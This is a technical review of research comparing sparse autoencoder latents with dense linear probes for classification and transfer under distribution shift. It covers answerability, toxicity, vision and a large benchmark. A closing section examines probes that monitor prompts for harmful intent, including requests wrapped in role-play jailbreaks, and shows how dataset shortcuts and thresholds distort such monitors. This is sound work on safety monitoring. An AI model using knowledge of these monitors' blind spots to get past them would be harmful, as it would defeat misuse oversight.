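When Heindrich and colleagues selected latents on each dataset separately, they found single latents with over 80% accuracy for every dataset. Even at layer 20, where transfer was worst, there were good latents for BoolQ, equations and celebrities, but the SQuAD search had picked different ones. They conclude that the standard search can easily fail even when good latents are available.

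This ceiling is too high to be explained by noise. If the classes are equal in size, a meaningless latent's accuracy on IDK's 484 examples has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. The best of 131,072 such latents would score about 4.5 standard deviations above the mean, or about 60%. On the 600 celebrity questions, the best would score about 59%.

High accuracy from the best latent doesn't show that the SAE learned the concept of answerability. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the best latents in SAEs with core components frozen at random values were about as accurate as those in fully trained SAEs. Among tens of thousands of directions, some will line up by chance with a real difference between two classes. Such a latent would also work on new examples from the same dataset, unlike a noise feature.

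Each dataset may have a good latent even if no single latent works for all of them. The best celebrity latent may detect famous names, and the best equation latent may detect undefined symbols. If those latents don't separate the classes on SQuAD, no rule that uses only SQuAD data could have selected them. Testing the target-selected latents on SQuAD would show whether the search missed good general latents or SQuAD provided no evidence for choosing them.

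Other studies give clearer examples of features that SAEs miss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) compared classifiers by F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on Imagenette, a small image dataset. A linear classifier on the original representation scored about 0.998, while the best combinations of latents scored 0.897 for a TopK SAE and 0.752 for a ReLU SAE. The linear classifier had more supervision, so part of the gap may come from training rather than the SAE dictionary.

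An SAE can also contain a feature but compute it incorrectly on unfamiliar inputs. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tests this with three hidden variables, two of which are active at a time. It trains SAEs on two of the three possible pairs, and even fully supervised SAEs fail to reconstruct the third pair. Sparse coding, which searches for a sparse solution for each input instead of using a fixed encoder, recovers all three variables. When an SAE fails this way, changing the encoder could help even if the dictionary stays the same.

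### Why the ceiling is not a transfer score

Suppose a researcher uses BoolQ's labels to choose a latent, then reports that "SAE latents detect unanswerable BoolQ questions with 80% accuracy." Someone monitoring a new kind of question would have no labels and wouldn't know which of the 131,072 latents to use. Presenting the 80% ceiling as transfer is therefore selection leakage, even if the researcher tests the latent on held-out BoolQ examples. Those examples give a fair estimate of how well a latent chosen on BoolQ performs on BoolQ, but they don't test how well a latent chosen on SQuAD would perform there.

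Testing ten SQuAD latents on the celebrity questions and reporting only the best is the same error, because the final choice depends on the labels of the target dataset. A fair transfer test would report the score of the latent ranked first on SQuAD, or the scores of all ten. In the answerability study, the three latents that did best on SQuAD also tended to transfer better in one comparison, but across other layers and settings this held only for the top latent.

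### A failed threshold can look like a missed feature

Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy and didn't refit the SQuAD latents on the other datasets, so they can't fully rule out the explanation in the first row of the table above. Some latents may rank the new questions well and fail only because of the old threshold, as the NQ-Open hallucination probe did on BioASQ.

Another study of answerability found that thresholds matter a great deal. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, worked with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT and four datasets of questions with passages, including SQuAD. At each layer and at several token positions, they subtracted the mean activation for answerable questions from the mean for unanswerable ones. They then added each resulting direction to the model's activations and measured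 how strongly it pushed the model to reply "unanswerable". If $p_i$ is the probability of the first token of that word on validation example $i$, the score is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

They kept the direction with the highest score, so they selected it by its effect on the model's behaviour rather than its accuracy as a classifier.

On the dataset used for training, this direction identified slightly fewer of the unanswerable questions than a logistic regression did (recall of about 83% against 87%). On other datasets, recall fell by an average of 7.4% for the direction and 30.2% for the logistic regression. A detector can get high recall by labeling too many questions unanswerable, but the direction also had a higher average F1 on three of the four datasets. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

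Lavi and colleagues kept the direction but reset its threshold using labelled examples from the target dataset, which improved performance by 2.7–23.7%. Performance then averaged only 2.6% below that of directions derived from the target itself. For these datasets, much of the apparent failure to transfer therefore came from the threshold. The same could be true of some SQuAD latents, though equations and celebrity questions differ more from SQuAD than these targets do.

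The better transfer in this comparison may not come from choosing directions by their effect on behaviour, because the two methods also fit their directions differently. A difference of means is less flexible than a logistic regression, so it is less able to fit quirks of the training data.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Heindrich and colleagues suggest that the search failed because of feature splitting and SAE training objectives that don't favour general features. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad latent with several narrow ones. A latent for mathematics, for example, may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. If answerability split in this way, one latent might respond to facts missing from a passage and another to unfamiliar names. A search on SQuAD would find the first but have no basis for selecting the second.

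*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a related problem in which a broad latent seems to represent a concept but fails to activate on some of its instances. Suppose one latent represents words that begin with S and another represents the word "snake". Their directions, $s$ and $t$, are perpendicular and have length 1, and the model's activation for "snake" is $s+t$. Reconstructing this vector with both latents requires two activations of 1, which gives an L1 penalty of 2. If the "snake" latent's direction is instead $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, that latent alone can reconstruct the vector with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, which gives a penalty of about 1.41. Training favours the smaller penalty, so the S latent stays inactive on "snake" even though it activates on other S words.

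Absorption could make a broad "cannot answer" latent look reliable on SQuAD but leave it inactive on questions with unfamiliar names, where a more specific latent fires instead. Like splitting, this would produce a poor transfer score and a high target-selected ceiling, so the ceiling alone is not enough to distinguish absorption from splitting.

Heindrich and colleagues don't test either mechanism. They find that the top latents have little similarity to one another and that larger sets of latents come closer to the dense probe's direction. They call this weak evidence that dense probes learn specialised directions made up of more general latents. It is weak because a larger set of directions chosen to predict the same label would tend to come closer to the dense probe anyway. Neither mechanism can be the whole explanation, because the dense probes don't use the SAE and still transferred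 unevenly.

A direct test could adapt the method that *A is for Absorption* applied to first letters. As *Tree SAE* (2026) describes it, that method counts a letter as split if adding another latent to a k-sparse probe raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. It then looks for absorption among the words that the top latents fail to detect. For answerability, a researcher could pool several types of unanswerable question, check whether each added latent covers a new type, and look for a specific latent that is active wherever the broad one fails.

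Some indirect evidence suggests that reducing absorption helps transfer. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) reports training SAEs with 30% of tokens replaced by "...", so that features that usually occur together would do so less often. With about 20 active latents per token, this reduced absorption in both models tested. The average AUROC on eight shifted datasets rose by 1.48% for Pythia-160M and 2.4% for Gemma-2-2B, but stayed below that of dense probes. But masking changes more than absorption. In the Pythia model, ordinary probing scores also rose by about two points, so the better transfer may reflect better latents overall.

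### Changes of language and image style

Transfer between languages looks more successful, although the shift is of a different kind. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, trained classifiers to detect toxic text in one language and tested them in others. They summed each latent's activations over a text, converted the total to 0 or 1, and trained a logistic regression on all the latents. The table gives F1 scores for Gemma 2 9B and the Jaccard similarity between the top 20 latents in English and those in each other language.

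| Test language | Trained on English | Trained on the test language | Overlap with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.888 | 0.973 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.768 | 0.926 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.710 | 0.945 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.592 | 0.856 | 0.061 |

Transfer from English lowers performance by an average of 0.19. Languages with more overlap have better transfer, and the order is the same in the instruction-tuned model. By contrast, overlap predicted transfer poorly for the hallucination neurons, but four languages are too few to establish a rule.

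Translating the texts into English barely changed the scores (0.708 instead of 0.710 for German), so language may not be the main obstacle. The datasets may differ in what they count as toxic, or translation may have softened the insults.

The main classifier used no feature selection, but Gallifant and colleagues also tried keeping only the latents with the largest mean differences in the training data. With ten latents, the average F1 in the multilingual tests was 0.72 to 0.79, depending on the layer, compared with 0.76 to 0.79 for all latents. A small set of latents can therefore transfer fairly well when the concept stays roughly the same. The reported scores for 10, 20 and 50 latents are identical to two decimal places at every layer, which is surprising and makes the comparison less certain.

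In the vision study, the image categories stay the same while the style changes. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trains linear classifiers on ImageNet photographs, using either a model's original embeddings or all the latents of an SAE. It tests both types of classifier on new photographs, sketches, photographs chosen to be difficult, and artistic images. Each cell gives the accuracy in per cent with the original embeddings, then with the SAE.

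| Model | ImageNet | New photos | Sketches | Difficult photos | Art |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.2 → 83.8 | 75.0 → 75.5 | 62.2 → 63.4 | 58.2 → 61.8 | 75.2 → 66.3 |
| CLIP | 79.7 → 81.9 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 57.5 → 55.8 |
| ResNet | 80.1 → 78.3 | 68.6 → 66.4 | 28.8 → 25.4 | 5.0 → 2.6 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

Olson and colleagues conclude that SAE features improve generalisation, but they did better in only five of the 12 comparisons on shifted data. Even for DINOv2, where they did better in three of four, the large loss on art lowers the average from 67.6% to 66.7%. Olson and colleagues also note that more tuning might have improved the classifiers on the original embeddings.

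Answerability changes more between datasets than the concepts in the language and vision studies do. An insult is usually still an insult in another language, and a sketch of a whale still shows a whale. To judge whether a question is answerable, however, the model has to check a passage in one dataset, look for an undefined variable in another and recall a fact about a person in a third. The main classifiers in the language and vision studies also had access to every latent, so selection couldn't exclude a useful feature, although the classifiers could still give it the wrong weight.

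## Feature selection across 113 classification datasets

The results above cover only one concept, answerability, so they can't show whether SAE latents are generally better probe inputs than the activations they come from. Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two on 113 datasets and found no overall advantage for SAE latents. Adding SAE probes to a set of standard classifiers did not improve performance on average on new examples from the same dataset. On eight datasets with a shifted test set, SAE probes usually did worse than logistic regression. The researchers had reached a more favourable conclusion earlier in the project, partly because they made some choices by looking at test scores.

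### Tasks, latents and baselines

Each task has two classes. The tasks range from easy ones, such as deciding whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence implies another. Kantamneni and colleagues ran the main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

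They took the residual stream at the last token in layer 20 and passed it through three Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. For each task, they ranked the latents by absolute mean difference on the training examples, kept the top $k$ (16 or 128), and trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty on them. This gave six SAE probes per task, one for each combination of SAE and $k$.

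The baselines use the residual stream directly:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

For each method, they tried ten settings and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation examples drawn from the training data. Each test set has at least 100 examples, and the average is 1,945.

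### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE probes would help someone who already has the baselines and can't see the test labels. In their "quiver of arrows" test, each method is an arrow. The researcher picks the arrow with the best validation AUROC and only then looks at its test AUROC. If $P$ is the set of baselines and $S$ the set of SAE probes, the value of adding SAEs is

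$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m^*(P\cup S)} - \mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{m^*(P)}, \qquad m^*(Q) = \arg\max_{m\in Q}\,\mathrm{AUROC}^{\text{val}}_m$$

An invented example shows why the order matters. Suppose logistic regression has a true AUROC of 0.85 on a task, and ten SAE probes all have a true AUROC of 0.84. On a test set of 100 examples, each measured score has a standard error of about 0.04. Much of that error is common to all the probes, because they face the same examples, so suppose that only 0.02 of it varies independently. The highest of ten such scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

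$$0.84 + 1.54 \times 0.02 \approx 0.871$$

| Procedure | Average reported AUROC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression alone | 0.850 |
| Best of ten SAE probes by test score | 0.871 |
| Best of all eleven by validation score | 0.842 |

Picking by test score turns a deficit of 0.01 into an apparent advantage of 0.02. Averaging over many datasets doesn't remove this error, because it has the same direction every time. Over 113 such tasks, the false advantage would be about nine standard errors from zero. Larger test sets do reduce the error; with 1,945 test examples, the best SAE probe would score about 0.847, and the advantage would disappear.

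The last row assumes a validation set as noisy as the test set. One of the ten SAE probes then comes out ahead about four times in five, although all ten are slightly worse than logistic regression. The quiver test therefore gives an unbiased score, but adding many weak methods lowers it. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that this puts SAEs at a disadvantage, but respond that the best SAE probe also loses in a direct comparison with the best baseline.

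### Results without a shift

With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, validation picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks $\Delta$ is zero by definition, so the whole drop comes from those 14.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested three difficult conditions in which they expected SAEs to be more useful, because a short list of meaningful features might keep a probe from overfitting.

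| Condition | Range tested | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | Logistic regression against one SAE probe |

None of them produced an average gain, even though validation picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets in some settings.

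The result for the smallest training sets is weak evidence about SAEs. With so few examples, several methods often reach a perfect validation score, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke every tie in favor of the SAE probe. Their selection of latents may have added to the problem, because they describe ranking the latents before splitting the training examples to tune the probe. Unless they repeated the ranking within each split, the SAE probes' validation scores were too high. That wouldn't affect any test score, but SAE probes would be picked from the quiver too often, which would understate their value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) avoids this by repeating feature selection and scaling in every training fold. It also removes test texts that appear in the training data.

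Wrong labels called for a different comparison because the validation labels were wrong too. If a fraction $c$ of labels in a balanced dataset is flipped at random, a probe's expected AUROC against the flipped labels is

$$0.5 + (1-2c)(\mathrm{AUROC}-0.5)$$

With 30% of labels flipped, a true gap of 0.05 between two probes shrinks to 0.02. Holding out a fifth of 1,024 examples gives about 205 for validation and a standard error of about 0.04, so choosing by validation score would often select the worse probe. Kantamneni and colleagues instead fixed one SAE probe in advance, using 128 latents from the smallest SAE. That probe still had the higher test AUROC in many individual cases, but not on average.

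These results could arise because the tasks may not match single features in the model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) avoids this mismatch by generating artificial activations from known features and using those features as the labels. The best SAE reached an F1 of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the activations reached 0.974. Imperfect SAEs can therefore produce a gap without such a mismatch, although the logistic regressions also had direct supervision for each feature.

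### Reading more than the last token

SAE probes have done better in studies that combine latents across a whole text. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in 2024 that such probes slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on a sample of 60 datasets, taking each latent's maximum over all tokens. The share of datasets on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then gave the baselines a comparable advantage, with a dense probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily, and the share fell to 8.7%. (The three percentages fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, not 60, so the changes rest on a handful of datasets.)

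*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out that the toxicity classifiers of Gallifant and colleagues used latents from many tokens, while their dense baseline used only the last token. It cautions against attributing the whole disagreement to this difference, because the two studies also differ in their models, selected features and classifiers. A matched comparison would keep the model, layer, data split and tuning budget fixed and vary the rest.

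### Choices made with test scores

Kantamneni and colleagues disclose one leak in their own study. They used test results to choose the SAEs and values of $k$ for the main comparison. They first trained probes on every available layer-20 SAE and compared average test AUROC across the tasks. Probes scored higher when they used more latents and when the SAE had more latents active per token, while dictionary size hardly mattered.

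This leak favours SAEs, so it can't explain why they did worse. It is also small, because the choice depended on an average over many tasks. If a researcher picked the best of the ten SAE probes in the invented example by their average over 113 tasks, luck would raise the chosen probe's average by only about 0.003, compared with 0.03 if the researcher picked the best probe separately for each task.

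The choice of layer favours the baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. In a discussion of the results, a reader objected that a concept might have its own latent at another layer. A dense probe can make up for a poor layer by combining many weakly related dimensions, but a probe with 16 latents can't. One of the researchers agreed in principle but replied that the choice probably made little difference. Adding every method at several layers to the quiver of methods would show whether it did.

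Test scores had a larger role in the project's first results. After a two-week research sprint on about 60 datasets, Kantamneni and Engels posted that SAE probes were a useful addition when data were scarce or labels were wrong. SAE probes had beaten the baselines in 27% of comparisons across datasets and training sizes, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 examples. For all their experiments, they had used the SAE that most often beat the baselines on test AUROC. They had also picked the best of the five baselines by test AUROC, which worked against the SAEs. A 27% win rate is of little practical use unless people can tell, without the test scores, when to use SAEs.

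The strongest claim was about training with wrong labels, where SAE probes won on more than 60% of datasets at the highest noise levels. But once half the labels are flipped, they contain no information about the true classes, and either probe would win about half the time. The margins can also be wide, because a probe trained on random labels may by chance pick up a real difference between the classes, in the right direction or the reverse.

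In their later *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels write that they had been excited about the wins on very noisy datasets. When they chose between methods by validation AUROC instead of taking the highest test AUROC, they could no longer reliably find the better one, and they concluded that the earlier wins were probably due to chance. The formula for flipped labels suggests some caution, because validation would struggle to identify the better method even if one existed. The comparison with a fixed SAE probe is better evidence. The final paper also had more datasets and stronger baselines, so no longer choosing by test AUROC explains only part of the reversal.

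### Eight shifted datasets

For eight of the tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues trained on the original data and tested on 300 examples from a different distribution.

| Original tasks | Shift |
|---|---|
| Three on whether a phrase appears in an English sentence | Text in another language |
| Three on facts about historical figures | Altered names, or cartoon characters |
| Two language-understanding benchmarks | Existing "extreme" versions of the same tasks |

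They compared logistic regression with one SAE probe, both with fixed weights. Logistic regression usually did better.

The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. With 300 examples and balanced classes, an AUROC near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.026, so small differences on a single dataset could be due to chance. Three of the eight shifts are changes of language, where the SAEs have a specific weakness. In the sprint, most differences outside translation were within the margin of error. Kantamneni and colleagues also didn't repeat this experiment on Llama.

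Their choice of SAE may have reduced the SAE probe's accuracy. In the main experiments, they used the SAEs with the most active latents per token, because those made better probes. For the shifted datasets, they used an SAE with 131,000 latents, about 114 of them active per token, although a version with 193 active per token existed. They chose it because Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring SAEs, had descriptions of its latents.

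Other researchers can run the tasks on their own SAEs with the *SAE Probes Benchmark*, a software package based on the study. It offers the normal, scarce-data and imbalanced settings but not the shifted one, so a good score is not evidence of transfer.

### Removing latents by their descriptions

One clear advantage of an SAE probe over a dense probe is that a person can read descriptions of its inputs. Kantamneni and colleagues tried to use this to remove spurious latents. For each of three shifted tasks on which SAE probes did badly, they selected the eight latents with the largest mean difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet described each latent from texts that activate it, and OpenAI's o1 ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. The researchers told o1 what the coming shift was and asked it to rank latents lower if they would be spurious under it. They then trained probes on the top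 latent, the top two, and so on up to all eight.

On the "living room" task, keeping only the top latent instead of all eight raised the AUROC on French text by 0.024. The same pruning raised the shifted AUROC by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. Pruning failed on the third task, identifying politicians among historical figures, according to the figure's caption and the appendix. The paper's main text says the AUROC "increases" by 0.077 on this task, but its conclusion that the task needs all eight latents makes sense only if the AUROC fell.

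Always keeping one latent would therefore have given no gain on average, since 0.024 + 0.052 − 0.077 is about zero. Keeping one latent where that helped and eight where it didn't would give an average gain of 0.025, but knowing where it helped requires the test labels.

Pruning also recovered little of the loss caused by the shift. The top "living room" latent has an AUROC of 0.99 on English text and 0.64 on French, so the probe with all eight latents must have scored about 0.62 on French. Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that spurious latents are not the main reason for the poor transfer. They had GPT-4o translate "living room" into 15 languages and found that the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and did not activate on the French one.

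The rankings for this task show how far descriptions can be trusted.

| Description (shortened) | o1's rank | AUROC on English validation data | AUROC on French test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living rooms or parlours | 1 | 1.000 | 0.640 |
| Indoor locations and times | 2 | 0.870 | 0.618 |
| Rooms or enclosed spaces | 3 | 0.690 | 0.474 |
| Parts of a house | 4 | 0.752 | 0.621 |
| Places and attractions | 5 | 0.670 | 0.453 |
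| Numbers and dates | 6 | 0.747 | 0.540 |
| Computing and engineering terms | 7 | 0.922 | 0.451 |
| Scientific experiments | 8 | 0.732 | 0.648 |

The latent that o1 ranked last scored highest on French, though its lead was well within the sampling error. Across all eight latents, the rank correlation between o1's order and the French scores is 0.17, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation is 0.75 without the latent o1 ranked last. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that the latent's description is inaccurate or that the French test set has a quirk that this latent detects.

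A latent's description can be inaccurate. One latent separates places in Italy from places elsewhere with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description is "names of researchers and scientific authors", so pruning by description would probably remove it.

Descriptions did help the researchers find shortcuts within a dataset. On a task that separates AI-written from human-written text, one latent reached an AUROC of 0.82 but was active mainly on punctuation. The AI texts in that dataset more often end with a full stop, and the human texts with a space. Like the metal tokens in the X-ray scans, this shortcut would still work on a held-out split. However, the dense probe gave the same clue, since it was also most active on punctuation when the researchers ran it on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text.

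### Whether pruning counts as transfer

The ranking used no labels from the shifted data, so it isn't selection leakage in the usual sense. But o1 had information about what the shift would be, which logistic regression had no way to use. The result is best described as transfer with a known shift. Testing this is reasonable if the probe's user would also know the shift in advance, for example that a monitor built on English text will run on French. The result doesn't show how well the probe would work under an unexpected shift.

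Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who worked on an earlier method of this kind, thinks that keeping or removing latents based on human understanding is a fair test. He sees the value in removing a known spurious cue without labelled data that separate it from the intended concept. His example is SHIFT, which removes latents judged irrelevant to the task. He and his colleagues used it on Bias in Bios, a dataset of biographies in which gender is a misleading clue to a person's profession.

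A fair comparison would give the baselines the same knowledge. Someone who expects French text could translate the training sentences and retrain the dense probe. *SHIFT relies on token level features to de bias Bias in Bios* reports that deleting gender-related words from the biographies and training an ordinary probe on the rest also removes the bias. The post concludes that the dataset is too easy to test SHIFT, not that the method is bad. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't give logistic regression an equivalent remedy on their three tasks, so even the two gains don't show that descriptions offer an advantage a dense probe can't match.

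### Why source validation data can't choose for a shifted target

Kantamneni and colleagues did not use the "quiver of arrows" approach, which selects the method with the best validation score, on the shifted datasets because their validation data came from the original distribution. A validation score estimates how well a method works on that distribution, and more data only make the estimate more precise. Random label errors shrink the gap between two methods but leave the better one ahead on average. A distribution shift can reverse their order, and selecting by validation score would then give the wrong method even with unlimited data from the original distribution.

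In the table above, the latent for computing terms ranked second on English validation data, at 0.922, and the latent for scientific experiments ranked sixth, at 0.732. On French text, the computing latent scored 0.451 and the experiments latent 0.648. The rank correlation between the English and French scores is 0.21, about as weak as for o1's ranking, although neither figure is precise with eight latents. The English ranking would have been a good guide if the test set had been more English sentences. The validation data are the same whether the test set is English or French, so no rule that uses only those data can choose correctly for both.

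Preferring a simpler probe doesn't avoid the problem. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that a classifier that depends on few features will generalise if the source and target overlap enough on the features that determine the label and those the classifier uses. The "living room" latent fails this condition because it was active almost whenever the phrase was present in the English training data, but French text often contains the phrase while the latent is inactive.

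Choosing features well requires some information about the target dataset. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) shows that the best set of input variables depends on the type of shift, and that even a spurious variable can be worth keeping under some shifts. The type of shift can't be observed directly, but it may leave traces in the unlabelled inputs, so the method uses several training datasets to learn which variables to use for which traces. For probes, this would mean selecting latents on several source datasets and checking which ones remain active on unlabelled target text, which would reveal, for example, a latent that never fires on French.

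## A classifier for harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a study of probes that recognise prompts from users who want help with something harmful. This task is much closer to monitoring a model for misuse than finding the phrase "living room" in a sentence. On unfamiliar prompts, a dense probe was almost perfect and probes on a few SAE latents were clearly worse, although the team had expected the sparse probes to do better. This result and negative results from other groups, including those on the 113 datasets, led the team to give SAE research a lower priority.

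### Familiar and unfamiliar prompts

The labels describe what the user wants, not how the model responds, so a harmful request is still labeled harmful when a jailbreak (wording meant to get past a model's refusals) succeeds.

For training, Smith and colleagues took harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, they wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, mostly role-play scenarios. They also embedded some prompts in harmless tasks, such as counting the words in a text, so that alarming content could appear in either class. The test set used different sources and transformations.

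| | Training and validation | Out-of-distribution test |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 4,046 and 1,014 | 3,850 |
| Sources | HarmBench, Alpaca | AdvBench (harmful requests), OR-Bench (prompts that models often refuse by mistake), an internal chat dataset |
| Jailbreaks | Four | Two new ones |
| Harmless transformations | Two | Two new ones |

The probes used layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Their inputs were either each feature's maximum over the prompt or its value at the token that ends the user's turn, and both gave similar results. Smith and colleagues tried the public Gemma Scope SAEs and versions they had trained further on chat conversations.

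The dense probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution set. Single latents did much worse and couldn't fit even the training data, although the best one from the chat-trained SAEs came close to the dense probe in some out-of-distribution tests. The post doesn't specify which data was used to choose the "best" latent. If it was the out-of-distribution set, that latent's score is an upper bound on how well a single latent chosen on other data could do there, and it was still below the dense probe's.

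To select larger sets of 2 to 50 latents, the researchers tried both mean differences and an L1 penalty, with similar results. With about 20 latents, the probes were nearly perfect on training and validation data but clearly worse than the dense probe on the out-of-distribution set. The extra chat training closed only about half of the gap.

The choice between these two rules therefore doesn't explain the failure. But both rules used only source data, so they could have missed latents that would have worked on the new prompts, as happened with answerable questions.

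### What the SAE leaves out

Smith and colleagues also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation vector. These probes can use every dimension of the reconstruction, so a poor choice of latents can't explain poor performance. The table shows how much lower their AUROC was than that of a dense probe on the original activations.

| SAE | Training | In-distribution test | Out-of-distribution test |
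|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further chat training | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

On familiar prompts, the reconstruction is almost as good as the original. On unfamiliar ones, the probe misranks about one pair in 20 instead of one in 1,000, a loss of 0.048. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the SAE discards information about harmful intent.

That is the most natural reading, but the test used fixed weights. To find out whether the information is missing, one would have to refit the probe on reconstructions of the new prompts.

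An earlier result also suggests that the part of an activation that an SAE leaves out can be informative. In 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to detect prompts related to bioweapons (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). A classifier that used only the residual (the original activation minus its reconstruction) did about as well as one that used the latents. They didn't investigate why, but suggested that the L1 penalty in SAE training makes latents less active than they should be, which would leave a trace of each one in the residual.

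### How good is an AUROC of 0.999?

A monitor that runs on every prompt needs a low false-alarm rate. Suppose it catches a share $t$ of harmful prompts when it flags 1% of harmless ones. The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the share caught against the share wrongly flagged. It can't rise above $t$ over the first hundredth of its range, or above 1 over the rest, so

$$\mathrm{AUROC} \le 0.01\,t + 0.99$$

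The formula gives a lower bound of 0.9 on $t$ when the AUROC is 0.999, but no useful lower bound when the AUROC is 0.95, which is roughly what the reconstruction probes achieved.

Classifiers with high AUROCs can still differ widely in how many harmful prompts they catch at a low false-alarm rate. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports results for 12 small models. One method of fitting a direction had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. A simpler method had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975, but caught 70.6%. ShieldGemma, a dedicated safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.939 and caught 30.4%.

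Dense probes don't always transfer as well as they did at Google DeepMind. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained them on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words (such as killing a computer process and killing a person). The probes for four base models had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt left out of training, but 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. A classifier trained only on the text of the XSTest prompts, with no access to the models, reached 0.64 on OR-Bench, just 0.03 below the weakest probe.

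The thresholds transferred badly too. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless but alarming prompts. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19–34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

Smith and colleagues also tested on OR-Bench prompts, but mixed them with other sources and didn't report a separate score. Mixing alone could hide a weakness this large only if very few of the harmful–harmless pairs came from within OR-Bench. If 10% did, an overall AUROC of 0.999 would require at least 0.99 on those pairs. The training data are a more likely explanation. Smith and colleagues had nine times as many examples, including harmless prompts built around harmful text. They also used an instruction-tuned model, whereas these scores from Tsatsos come from base models.

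Scores may also depend on whether the harmful and safe prompts come from the same dataset. Llorente-Saguer's directions separated HarmBench requests from XSTest's safe prompts with an AUROC of 0.979. Tsatsos's probes scored lower at separating those safe prompts from XSTest's unsafe ones, even though they had been trained on XSTest. Prompts from different datasets differ in more than harmfulness, which can make them easier to tell apart.

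### Question marks in the harmless data

Inspecting SAE latents helped Smith and colleagues find such a difference in their own data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated HarmBench from Alpaca appeared to respond to question marks. The researchers checked the prompts and found that only Alpaca contained questions, while all the harmful examples were instructions. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, and removed them before the final comparison.

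The cleaning also helped the dense probe, which would presumably have learned the same shortcuts as the sparse ones and done worse on new prompts without it. The final scores therefore understate the value of inspecting latents, because they compare the probes only after the inspection had improved both kinds.

A single punctuation mark can produce an almost perfect score. Llorente-Saguer reports that all AdvBench prompts ended in punctuation, compared with 0.1% of Alpaca prompts and none in HarmBench. A classifier that checks only for this would have an AUROC of

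$$0.5 + \frac{1.000-0.001}{2} \approx 0.9995$$

on AdvBench against Alpaca, and 0.50 on HarmBench against Alpaca. Llorente-Saguer removed the final punctuation from every prompt before fitting any direction. (The paper also gives 0% for XSTest, although that set contains questions, so its counts may not be fully reliable.)

Bricken and colleagues found a less obvious flaw in their bioweapons data. One of the latents with a large weight towards "harmless" was active on requests for academic formatting, such as a word count or italic headings. It was active in 10–15% of the examples in several synthetic datasets, mostly harmless ones. Removing it and retraining the classifier lowered performance on most of the synthetic datasets but made no difference on prompts written by people, as one would expect if the latent tracked a quirk of the synthetic data. In a separate stress test, the classifier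 trained on raw activations was vulnerable to the same shortcut, although this was not obvious from its weights.

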